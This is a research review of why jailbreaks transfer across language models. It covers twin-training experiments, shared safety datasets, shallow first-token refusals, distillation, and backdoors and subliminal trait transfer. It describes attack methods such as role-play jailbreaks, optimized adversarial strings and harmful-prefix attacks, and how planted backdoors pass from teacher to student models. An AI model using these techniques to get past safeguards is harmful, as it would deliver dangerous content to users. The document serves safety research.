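The judge is another weak point. It counts non-refusals rather than harmful responses, and it often mislabels refusals as compliance. By its labels the models failed to refuse 53% of the time, but a manual check of 400 responses suggests the true figure is about 28%. These errors could make twins look more alike than they are, because twins write nearly identical responses and the judge would mislabel both in the same way. To check for this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written which. By their labels, the twins still agreed more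 closely than the other pairs, by 0.156 in raw correlation, compared with 0.203 by the judge's labels. The interval around the human figure is wide (0.036 to 0.294) but excludes zero. Counting only responses the judge labeled harmful also left the order of the three kinds of pair unchanged, at 0.986, 0.836 and 0.803. The exact numbers may be off, but the ranking looks sound.

### What the common core consists of

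Separately trained models share a rough ordering of prompts from weak to strong, not a fixed list of jailbreaks that work on every model. When the researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs, only 0.5% of the prompts, or about 16, reliably broke all of them. A similar number got through at most one time in ten on every model. The rest fell between these extremes, and even those that are effective against most models will have exceptions.

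One explanation for this ordering is that the models represent language in similar ways, so the same disguises work on them. Angell and colleagues found some support for this in the observational part of their study. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful questions (10,329 inputs) and ran them on 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. For each pair of models, they measured how often the jailbreaks that were strong on one also worked on the other.

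They measured the similarity of two models without using any harmful prompts. Each model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and prompts that the model treats as alike have representations close together. For every prompt in a harmless set, one finds its k nearest neighbors within model A and its k nearest neighbors within model B, then counts how many appear on both lists. The similarity score is the average share of common neighbors:

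similarity(A, B) = average over prompts x of |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

Here N_A(x) is the set of the k prompts closest to x in model A. If k is 10 and, on average, four of a prompt's ten neighbors are the same in both models, the similarity is 0.4. The measure depends only on which prompts lie close together, so it works even when the two models' representations have different lengths. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5.

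A jailbreak was more likely to transfer to a second model if it was strong on the first and if the two models had similar representations. The first finding fits the twin experiment well, since it would follow if prompts ranked in roughly the same order on different models. The second is harder to interpret because models from one family tend to have similar pretraining text and safety training as well as similar representations, and any of these could cause the transfer. Comparing existing models can't settle whether similar representations are themselves a cause, so Angell and colleagues added a distillation experiment to test this.

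They also found that persona-based jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher-based ones. Their explanation is that attacks in ordinary language exploit representations that models have in common, while ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. A simpler explanation may be that small models can't decode some ciphers that large models can, and so can't comply with the requests inside. Some of the 20 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters.

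A model's resemblance to other models also predicts its overall vulnerability. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected responses from 82 models by 24 providers to a common set of 2,622 prompts. They converted each response into numbers that reflect its meaning and placed the models on a map where those that answer alike lie close together. This requires only the models' responses, so it works for commercial models whose internals are secret. To estimate a new model's attack success rate, they gave it a small sample of the prompts, located it on the map and compared it with models whose rates were already known.

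In one test, Helm and colleagues tried to pick out the most vulnerable quarter of the models using only 50 prompts, about 2% of the full set. A perfect ranking would score 1 and random guessing about 0.25. The map alone scored 0.87, and combining it with a direct count of successful attacks raised the score to 0.94. But the combination gives the direct count 84% of the weight on average, so with 50 prompts it relies mostly on ordinary testing. The map is most useful with five prompts or fewer, when a direct count is too noisy to be informative.

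More surprisingly, maps built from responses to prompts that a classifier had labeled harmless predicted attack success about as well as maps built from a typical category of harmful prompts. The way a model answers in general evidently carries information about its safeguards. Common ancestry would explain this, since models with the same base or training data would have similar ways of answering and similar vulnerabilities. The study doesn't test that explanation, though, and it predicts only how often models break. The twin experiment found that how often a model breaks and which prompts break it can depend on different things, so two models close together on the map could have equal attack success rates but be vulnerable to quite different prompts.

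### Fragile features, and attacks that fail to transfer

The idea that separately trained models share weaknesses because they learn similar patterns predates chatbots. It comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier mislabels them. These images often fool classifiers other than the one they were made for. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argued that this happens because image data contains faint patterns that help predict the correct label but that a tiny alteration can reverse. A classifier trained for accuracy will use these patterns, and so will others trained on similar images.

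In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image so that a classifier mistook it for some other class, then relabeled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labeled as cats, for example. Yet a new classifier trained on these images did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. Only the faint patterns in the altered images connected them to their new labels, so those patterns must be useful for recognizing real images. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the kinds of network that learned most from such a training set were the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

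If the theory applies to jailbreaks, safety training teaches models to recognize harmful requests by cues that usually work but that an attacker can easily remove or disguise. Models that learn from similar text and refusals would then rely on the same cues. This is plausible and fits the finding that runs differ in which disguised requests they register as harmful. But none of the studies discussed here includes an equivalent of the relabeling experiment for jailbreaks, so the explanation remains an analogy.

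There is also direct evidence against a simple version of this explanation, in which models share the same fragile features. The closest counterpart to an adversarial image is a string of odd characters that a computer search has optimized to break a particular language model. If models relied on the same fragile features, a string that breaks one should often break others. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. They also found that models whose safety training used preference optimization were very hard to break with these strings, even when the search targeted them directly, while models trained only by fine-tuning on examples were highly susceptible. This suggests that the method of safety training strongly affects how vulnerable a model is to such strings, whatever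 it learned in pretraining.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues optimized images to jailbreak models that accept both pictures and text. They used more than 40 such models, including 18 they had trained for the purpose. The images jailbroke the models they were made for but had almost no effect on others, even when two models contained the same language model or the same image-processing network. Sharing a large pretrained component was therefore not enough for these attacks to transfer.

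Attacks partly transferred in two cases, between models that had the same pretrained parts and starting weights but slightly different training data, and between successive checkpoints of a single model in training. Both cases are closer to the twins than to separate generations. An optimized attack apparently depends on fine details of one network, and those details survive only when very little has changed. This is consistent with the Gemma replays.

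The attacks that work across models therefore seem to be mainly those in ordinary language, such as role-play, that exploit something general about how chat models behave. The shared-features theory grew out of optimized attacks, which transfer worst between language models, so it may not explain these attacks even if it is right about images. A simpler explanation is that all these models learn to follow instructions and stay in character, and a harmful request in a convincing story brings that training into conflict with their training to refuse.

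The twin experiment also doesn't show that the core comes from pretraining. The models in the 10,800 pairs with different pretraining data all had the same safety training examples. If those examples failed to cover some kind of disguise, all 150 models would have that gap, whatever text their base models had learned from.

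## Reused safety data and training recipes

Gaps in the shared safety examples are only one possible reason all the models in the twin experiment share weak points. The models also went through the same training steps, which might produce the same kind of fragile refusal whatever the examples. A developer could fill a gap in the examples with new data, but that wouldn't help much if the training method is at fault.

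### Where the same safety data turns up

The clearest record of reuse comes from open models, whose developers publish their training data. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists three safety datasets in its fine-tuning data: 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from WildGuardMix and 10,983 from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline. The preference stage draws on the same three datasets, so a kind of request missing from fine-tuning is probably missing there too. OLMo 2 reused this recipe, and Olmo 3 kept the safety prompts but paired them with new answers. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model from another group. In one of its fine-tuning experiments, the same three datasets made up 10% of the training tokens.

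Researchers who study safety training also start from these sets. For the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team used WildJailbreak's training prompts to run reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model. *ReSI* (October 2026), a safety-training method, still starts from the same prompts. WildJailbreak dates from June 2024, so it can't contain examples of later techniques.

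Safety datasets with different names may overlap. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak both draw on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two other popular datasets, come from the same group and share many prompts. A developer who replaces one public dataset with another may therefore close fewer gaps than expected.

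None of these cases shows whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google reuses one model's safety data to train the next. The closest case from a leading commercial developer is DeepSeek's reuse of some of V3's fine-tuning data to train R1, but that data may not have included any safety examples.

Reusing safety data doesn't guarantee the same result, even on a test from the same source. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the WildJailbreak dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on it complied with 1.7% of the harmful prompts in the dataset's test portion. On the same test, where higher scores are safer, Ettinger and colleagues report 76.8 for OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model and 69.1 for Olmo 3's. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 25.6, and its successor, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 71.7 after a longer run of reinforcement learning. These comparisons can't isolate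 the effect of the safety data because other things also changed.

### Changing only the safety data

Chang and colleagues isolated the effect of the safety data. They repeated the post-training of the three base models from one pretraining recipe, but replaced all 110,800 safety examples. The new examples came from five public sets: PKU-SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF, and two sets from NVIDIA. They kept the number of refusals of harmful requests at 52,123 and left the other 755,338 fine-tuning examples and the preference stage unchanged. They trained six new models, using two seeds per base model, and six more from two other pretraining recipes.

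Sharing a pretraining run had about the same effect with the new safety data as with Tülu 3's. For the same base models and seeds, it raised the correlation between two models' vulnerability profiles by 0.178 with the new data and by 0.175 with Tülu 3's.

The average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25%. The researchers had expected it to rise, presumably because most of the test prompts come from WildJailbreak, which the new data doesn't include. With the other two pretraining recipes, the rate fell from about 52% to 36% and 38%.

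The true drop may be much smaller, because the judge often mistakes refusals for compliance. In a manual check of responses the judge had labeled as non-refusals, across all 25 pretraining recipes, only about 53% were actual non-refusals with Tülu 3's data, compared with about 76% with the new data. Applying these shares gives true rates of roughly 26% for Tülu 3's data and 19% for the new data, and their margins of error just overlap. But for this one pretraining recipe, the share with Tülu 3's data was about 75%, based on only ten responses. If that figure is right, the rate did fall by about half.

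The table shows how closely pairs of models with the same pretraining text agree prompt by prompt, measured by average corrected correlation. In the first two rows, both models in each pair were trained on Tülu 3's safety data.

| What two models share | All prompts | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Safety data only | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
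| Pretraining run only | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Neither | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Across all prompts, two models from different pretraining runs with the same safety data agree far more (0.814) than two models from the same pretraining run with different safety data (0.558). Chang and colleagues had predicted that the second figure would exceed 0.811. When it didn't, they limited their conclusion about pretraining runs to models with the same post-training. A developer who keeps an old base model but replaces its safety data can therefore change many of the model's weak points.

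But nearly all of this effect comes from the WildJailbreak prompts. Tülu 3's data contains 49,965 training examples from the same collection, so the change removed examples that closely resembled the test. On HarmBench's jailbreaks, by contrast, sharing the run produces more agreement (0.821) than sharing the safety data (0.773). The researchers made this split after seeing the results, but the difference is too large to be noise. It suggests that safety data largely determines how a model handles prompts that resemble its examples, while the model keeps most of its base model's weaknesses on prompts disguised in other ways.

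This only partly supports the idea that reused data leaves the same gaps. Models trained on different safety data still agree fairly well on HarmBench's jailbreaks, even when they come from different runs (0.684). Either both data sets don't cover many of the same disguises, or some disguises work regardless of the data.

Even after the safety data changed, a model's profile still matched its own pretraining run best among all 75 in 12 of 12 cases, but the margins were small. The average correlation was 0.530 with the right run and 0.501 with the closest wrong one. With 50 random prompts instead of the full set, the match was correct only 14% of the time, compared with 98% when the safety data was the same.

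Besides covering different requests, the two data sets differ in their refusals of harmless prompts. Tülu 3's set contains 10,087 of these refusals and the new one contains none, so the models may also have learned different general habits of refusing. About 4% of the examples in the unchanged preference stage matched prompts removed from fine-tuning, which may have made the effect of the change look smaller.

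### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Reused data can also carry a weakness outside its safety examples. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, searched all 939,343 of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples for ones that look harmless but make a model easier to jailbreak. They estimated each example's gradient, the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights, and compared it with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe responses. They then removed the 20% of examples that matched most closely and trained three small models on the rest.

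The success rate of an attack that appends an optimized string to each request then fell from 47.7% to 37% on a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% on a Llama model and from 48% to 41% on an OLMo 2 model. A conventional filter, which used a language model to grade each example's content for safety, barely changed the rates (47.3%, 39% and 46%).

Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients with a single small Qwen model, yet removing the flagged examples also lowered attack success on Llama and OLMo. The same examples apparently weaken quite different base models, so reusing a data mix across projects could spread this weakness. These examples aren't the main cause, since more than three-quarters of the original attack success remained in each model after their removal. Many of them were failed code runs and arithmetic problems told as stories. The researchers call this pattern suggestive and don't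 claim that such examples cause the harm.

### Two ways that safety training fails

The distinction between gaps in the data and faults in the method goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, which it called mismatched generalization and competing objectives.

Mismatched generalization means that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. Pretraining covers a huge range of text, so a model may learn to read rare languages and simple encodings. Safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary language. When a harmful request is written in a form that only pretraining covered, the model can interpret it but hasn't learned to refuse it, so it answers.

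A more capable successor can understand disguised requests that its predecessor couldn't, so the same safety data covers a smaller share of what the model understands. This could explain why weaknesses return even after a developer has improved its safety data. Wei and colleagues argued that scaling up may therefore make the problem worse unless safety training expands too. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

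Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These competing objectives let an attacker write a prompt in which refusing would go against the first two, for example by steering the model toward an agreeable opening that a refusal would rarely follow. More data or a larger model won't remove the conflict, because it comes from the training objectives themselves.

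Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 with attacks built on these two ideas. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 taken or adapted from the developers' own red-teaming. The developers had already worked on requests like these, so safety training on a topic evidently doesn't block every disguised request about it. The researchers also altered some attacks to check the explanation. For example, GPT-4 stopped giving harmful answers when they replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without judging its quality, so the rates may overstate the harm.

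These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis but notes that the exact reasons for many failures remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining techniques a model can resist individually provide further support for mismatched generalization.

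### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training is flawed because it mainly changes how a response begins. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. A base model can already continue a refusal, so safety training only has to teach it to start one. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but that rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal, using the most effective wording. The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

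To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues fed a chat model and its base model the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at each position. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(t) = Σ over tokens v of p_chat(v) × log(p_chat(v) / p_base(v))

Here p_chat(v) and p_base(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to token v at position t. D is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. D was large for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller afterwards, so the chat model predicted the rest of the answer much as the base model did. When the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

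This happens partly because of how supervised fine-tuning measures error. The loss for an example answer is the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Suppose, for illustration, that the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01 and each later word a probability of 0.95. The first word adds 4.6 to the loss and each later word about 0.05, so training concentrates on the first word. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this under stated assumptions, for both fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. If the first update barely changes predictions late in the response, the same is true of later updates throughout training.

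The training examples also contribute to shallow refusals, because people who write refusals put them at the start, and hardly anyone would write an answer that begins to help with a crime and then stops. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill this gap by itself, because a model that has learned to refuse at once almost never produces a harmful opening that the training could penalize. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that developers often penalize a model for drifting far from its behavior before this training, which favors small changes to the opening. A developer could replace every harmful request in the data and still get shallow refusals, as long as the examples kept the same form and the training kept the same objective.

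*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualified this idea by finding that models still register harm internally when they are far into a harmful response. Repeating the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn was enough to trigger a refusal partway through the response. This suggests that the model can still recognize the harm at that point but hasn't been trained to act on it.

### What changes to the recipe have achieved

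The later stages of a recipe can also weaken refusals in the same way across models. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model had an average safety score of 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 87.2 after preference optimization and 85.5 after reinforcement learning. The 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 94.4 to 89.0 and then 88.3. Both start from Llama base models, but refusals also declined in the Allen Institute's 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which follows a similar recipe on a different base. When Chang and colleagues ran their jailbreak prompts on its three stages, the share of responses the judge marked as non-refusals rose from 25% to 39% and then 43%. These models also have much of their data in common, so the training stages may not be the only cause. Olmo 3.1 Think became safer with more reinforcement learning, so the decline isn't inevitable.

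The best evidence that the training recipe matters independently of the data comes from an experiment that kept the data source fixed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on BeaverTails in two ways and tested it on three other collections of harmful requests. With standard preference optimization, the model gave harmful responses 58.5% of the time on average. When the researchers presented the examples in planned stages, the rate was 24.4%, with half as much data. The model's accuracy score was 61.0 in both cases. Meade and colleagues' comparison of preference optimization with fine-tuning alone supports the same conclusion.

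Other changes aim directly at shallow refusals. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This extended the effect of training further into the response and often made the model more robust to common attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The trained model then differs from the untrained one throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, instead of mainly in the first few words. But when the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. Safety may still depend on one point, now the decision instead of the first few words, though the researchers also found that training made the reply itself more robust.

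OpenAI has made two broader changes. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason over written safety rules before it answers. A rule can apply to a disguised request even if no training example used that disguise, so this might reduce mismatched generalization, provided the model recognizes the request. Safe-completion training rewards useful answers that stay within the rules, such as general information without dangerous details, more than flat refusals. That should ease the conflict between helping and refusing, but it makes the non-refusal rate a poor measure of safety, because safe partial answers count as non-refusals. Comparing models released before and after either change can't show how much that change achieved if the base model and the data changed too.

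### Separating data, recipe and base model

An experiment that varied the base model, safety data and training recipe together could separate their effects. It could use three of the existing 1-billion-parameter base models, two sets of safety data and two recipes, with two seeds for each combination, making 24 models. Chang and colleagues post-trained more than six times as many, so the experiment would be feasible.

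The two data sets should differ in a known way. Each could leave out one attack technique that the other includes, while both contain the same number of refusals of harmful requests and the same number of refusals of harmless ones. The replacement should also cover the preference stage, which the twin study left unchanged. One recipe could use standard fine-tuning and preference optimization, and the other could add answers that recover from a harmful opening. The test prompts should come from sources that neither data set uses, since the WildJailbreak results show how much a shared source can distort the comparison.

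If gaps in the safety data cause the vulnerabilities, models should fail on the technique missing from their own data under both recipes and on all three base models. If the recipe causes them, how often a model continues a harmful opening with more harmful text should depend on the recipe and hardly at all on the data. Weaknesses that remain in a base model whichever data and recipe are used would come from pretraining.

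The effects may not simply add up. In the twin study, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.171 when two models had the same safety data but by only 0.088 when the data differed. The experiment needs to test every combination of the three factors, because changing one at a time would miss such interactions.

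## Distillation and training on model outputs

People used to write most of the answers used to train chat models, including refusals, but other models now write many of them. For example, DeepSeek's R1 wrote answers to Olmo 3's safety prompts. A model trained on another model's answers might also pick up that model's weaknesses, even if the two share no weights.

### How a student learns from a teacher

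*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes two main forms of distillation. In text-based distillation, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student trains on the answers, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In probability-based distillation, the student also learns how likely the teacher was to write other tokens at each position. The student is usually trained to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the teacher's, the same measure Qi and colleagues used to compare chat models with their base models.

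Suppose a teacher model gives a probability of 0.95 to a word that opens a refusal and 0.05 to one that opens a helpful answer. A single sampled answer will probably be a refusal, which gives a student model trained on it no information about the alternative. If the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities instead, it also learns that the helpful opening had a probability of 0.05.

Developers distill mainly because small models are cheaper to run, and a small model that learns from a large one can do better on particular tasks than one trained from scratch. Google and OpenAI sell services that let customers train small models on the answers of large ones. Outsiders often have only a model's text to train on. OpenAI, for instance, doesn't reveal o1-mini's token probabilities. But a developer can see all the probabilities from its own older models, so it can train a successor on either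 the text or the probabilities.

### Three explanations for a weak student

A distilled model may be easy to jailbreak because it copied the teacher's weaknesses, in which case it should fail on the same prompts as the teacher. Or it may have failed to copy the teacher's safeguards, perhaps by learning how refusals sound without learning when to refuse. It would then fail on prompts that the teacher handles safely. The training may also have erased safeguards the student already had, which could happen with any teacher or without one.

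Any of the three could raise the student's overall attack success rate. Telling them apart requires comparing responses to the same prompts from the teacher and from the student before and after training.

### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues tested whether similar internal representations cause jailbreaks to transfer by using distillation to make models more similar. They trained a Qwen model on a Llama model's answers, a smaller Llama model on that Qwen model's answers, and a larger Qwen model on a Gemma model's answers.

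Each teacher answered about 52,000 harmless instructions and no harmful ones. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers added 5,120 refusals that the student had written before training. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the Gemma and Qwen pair and by between 0.10 and 0.12 for the other two pairs. Most of the rise came early in training.

The researchers then took jailbreaks that were strong on the student and measured how well they worked on the teacher. Success on the teacher rose in all three pairs. Character strings optimized against the student also transferred better after distillation.

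Inheritance runs in the other direction, from teacher to student, and the experiment provides only indirect evidence of it. The teacher didn't change, so the rise must reflect a change in which jailbreaks were strong on the student. The student may have acquired some of the teacher's weaknesses, or it may have lost weaknesses that the teacher didn't have, perhaps because of the added refusals. Such a loss would leave mainly jailbreaks that work on many models. Angell and colleagues say that students "immediately inherit" their teachers' vulnerabilities, but this measurement can't establish that. Training the same student on a third model's answers would help show whether it had become more like its own teacher in particular.

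Distillation within one family, such as from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 3-billion-parameter one, barely changed the models' similarity. The researchers point out that small models in a family are often already distilled, or share training data with the larger ones. The same may be true of successive generations from one developer. If so, the experiment is weak evidence of how much distilling from a predecessor would increase similarity, though earlier distillation could be one reason the models are alike.

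### A safe teacher and a less safe student

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to pass on a teacher's refusals directly. They trained three open chat models on the answers that OpenAI's o1-mini gave to 28,190 safety prompts in ten languages, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. They then tested the models on a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge.

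The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. All three students did worse than that beforehand, and in the main runs all three became less safe:

| Student | Before | Trained on all of o1-mini's answers | Trained on its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated runs confirmed the rise for Gemma, which averaged 19.7% over five runs, and a smaller rise for Qwen. The rise for Llama could have been due to chance. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave 19.8%, so LoRA didn't cause the rise. Three larger student models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe.

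Zhang and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the students may have amplified the teacher's weaknesses. They report failure rates overall and by language, but they don't compare the teacher's and the students' failures prompt by prompt. The overall rates still limit how many failures the students could have copied. Gemma failed on 21.6% of prompts and o1-mini on 3.1%, so even if Gemma failed on every prompt that o1-mini did, those prompts would account for only about a seventh of Gemma's failures.

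At least 16.6% of the prompts were new failures for Gemma, while its teacher, o1-mini, failed on at most 3.1%. So on at least 13.5% of the prompts, or about 425, the trained Gemma gave an unsafe answer where neither o1-mini nor the original Gemma had. On those prompts, the training removed a safeguard without replacing it with the teacher's. Gemma could still have picked up a more general weakness from o1-mini that doesn't show up on the same prompts, but only a closer comparison could detect that.

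The last column of the table shows that the type of answer mattered. A judge model classified 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" responses, which discuss a sensitive subject in detail while staying safe. After the students trained on only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen were safer than at the start, and Gemma's rise shrank by more than half.

The student models may have learned from o1-mini to discuss sensitive subjects without also copying its safeguard, which is knowing where to stop. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini answered that nothing he did could be separated from his crimes. The distilled Gemma also condemned him but then listed ideas of his that had appealed to Germans, including antisemitism.

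The researchers also blame catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier learning. The students' scores on a mathematics test fell by about 5 to 8 percentage points. But they fell about as much after training on simple refusals, when two of the students became safer, so general forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Those two students may have learned to refuse more often in general, which would make them look safer without improving their judgment.

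### Losing refusals to harmless data

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, provide clearer evidence of erasure. They distilled larger chat models into smaller ones from the same family, using harmless instructions from a public collection called Dolly. The students learned partly from the collection's reference answers and partly from the teacher's probabilities. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each student on the reference answers without a teacher. These are the attack success rates on the safety test where each student got worst after distillation:

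| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data damaged Gemma and Qwen as much without a teacher model as with one, so their damage can be explained without assuming that the teacher passed on a weakness. Llama suffered considerably more damage with a teacher, and the reason isn't clear from the overall rates.

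The damage also depended on formatting. The table gives results for training in the chat format, which marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin. When Budathoki and colleagues used plain text instead, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2%. Chat-format training also shifted the student's refusal direction and made harmful prompts harder to tell apart from harmless ones in its internal activity, while plain-text training largely preserved both the direction and the separation. So chat-format training seems to have weakened the safeguard itself, rather than only changing how the student worded its answers.

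Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but in their results it seems to depend more on whether the teacher and student used the same format. Llama's rate on HarmBench was 39.8% when both used the chat format and 29.8% when both used plain text. When the formats differed, it stayed between 11% and 14%, whichever model had the chat format. Gemma also stayed close to its starting rates when the formats differed. Perhaps the student learned less when its teacher received the prompt in a different format.

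### What sampled text leaves out

Weaknesses might pass more easily through probabilities than through text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* by planting two properties in Qwen and Gemma teachers. One was knowledge of a benchmark, gained by training on its questions or similar ones. The other was a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the teacher refuse any request containing a certain trigger. They then distilled each teacher using either text or probabilities. The material was unrelated to either property, with ordinary questions in some runs and sequences of numbers in others.

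The benchmark knowledge passed from teacher to student through sampled text, apparently even when the text was number sequences. The clearest case is a small Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, a science test. After training on number sequences, it scored 56.3% if its teacher had been trained for the test and 47.4% if its teacher had not. On GPQA, a harder science test, the scores were 29.8% and 28.3%, a difference too small to mean much.

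The backdoor hardly transferred to students trained on the teachers' text. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests that contained the trigger, while these students refused 1.7% on average, compared with 2.2% for the original models. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused about 20% on average. One of them, which had learned from answers to ordinary questions and whose trigger consisted of common words, refused 85.5%.

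Mansurov and colleagues attribute the difference to how widely each property affects the teacher's outputs. Benchmark training changes predictions in many places, but a backdoor affects them only when the trigger appears, and the sampled text never contained the backdoored behavior. Most of the results come from a single training run, but the gap between 1.7% and 85.5% is far too large to be noise.

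A jailbreak weakness resembles a backdoor because the model behaves well until the input takes a particular form. If the analogy holds, rare weaknesses should seldom pass to a student model through a teacher's harmless text but might pass through its output probabilities. A developer's own successor models would then be more exposed than a competitor's copy trained only on text. The analogy is loose, though, because the backdoor caused refusals while a jailbreak prevents them, and a weakness to role-play may come from broad habits that affect many ordinary answers.

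Distillation can also amplify a teacher model's traits. Chaudhari and colleagues found that biases planted in a teacher often appeared more frequently in its students' answers than in its own.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The experiments with number sequences build on *Subliminal Learning*, a July 2025 paper by Cloud, Le and colleagues. They had a teacher model that prefers owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a student model on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through data that looked harmless. If this happens in practice, a developer can't reliably keep a student from inheriting such traits by reading the teacher's answers and deleting the bad ones.

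Cloud and colleagues reported that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. They support this with a theorem, whose core is easiest to see for a squared-error loss and small changes. Let the teacher differ from the shared starting model by a small change in weights Δ_T, and let J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One training step toward the teacher's outputs then changes the student's weights by

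Δ_S ≈ η Jᵀ J Δ_T

where η is the step size. Multiplying by Δ_T gives

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0

So the student moves toward the teacher in weight space, or at least not away from it, whatever the training prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

This condition matters because successive versions of a model often share a starting point. According to a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

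In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning comes from one fine-tuning method, LoRA. LoRA adds a product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix, and its rank sets how thin they are. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning.

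The effect also depended on context. In one setting, a student named the wolf about 50% of the time when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) as the training, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt. This dependence may limit the effect less in ordinary use, because developers train and run chat models in the same chat format, and the researchers found that the markers of that format could be enough shared context.

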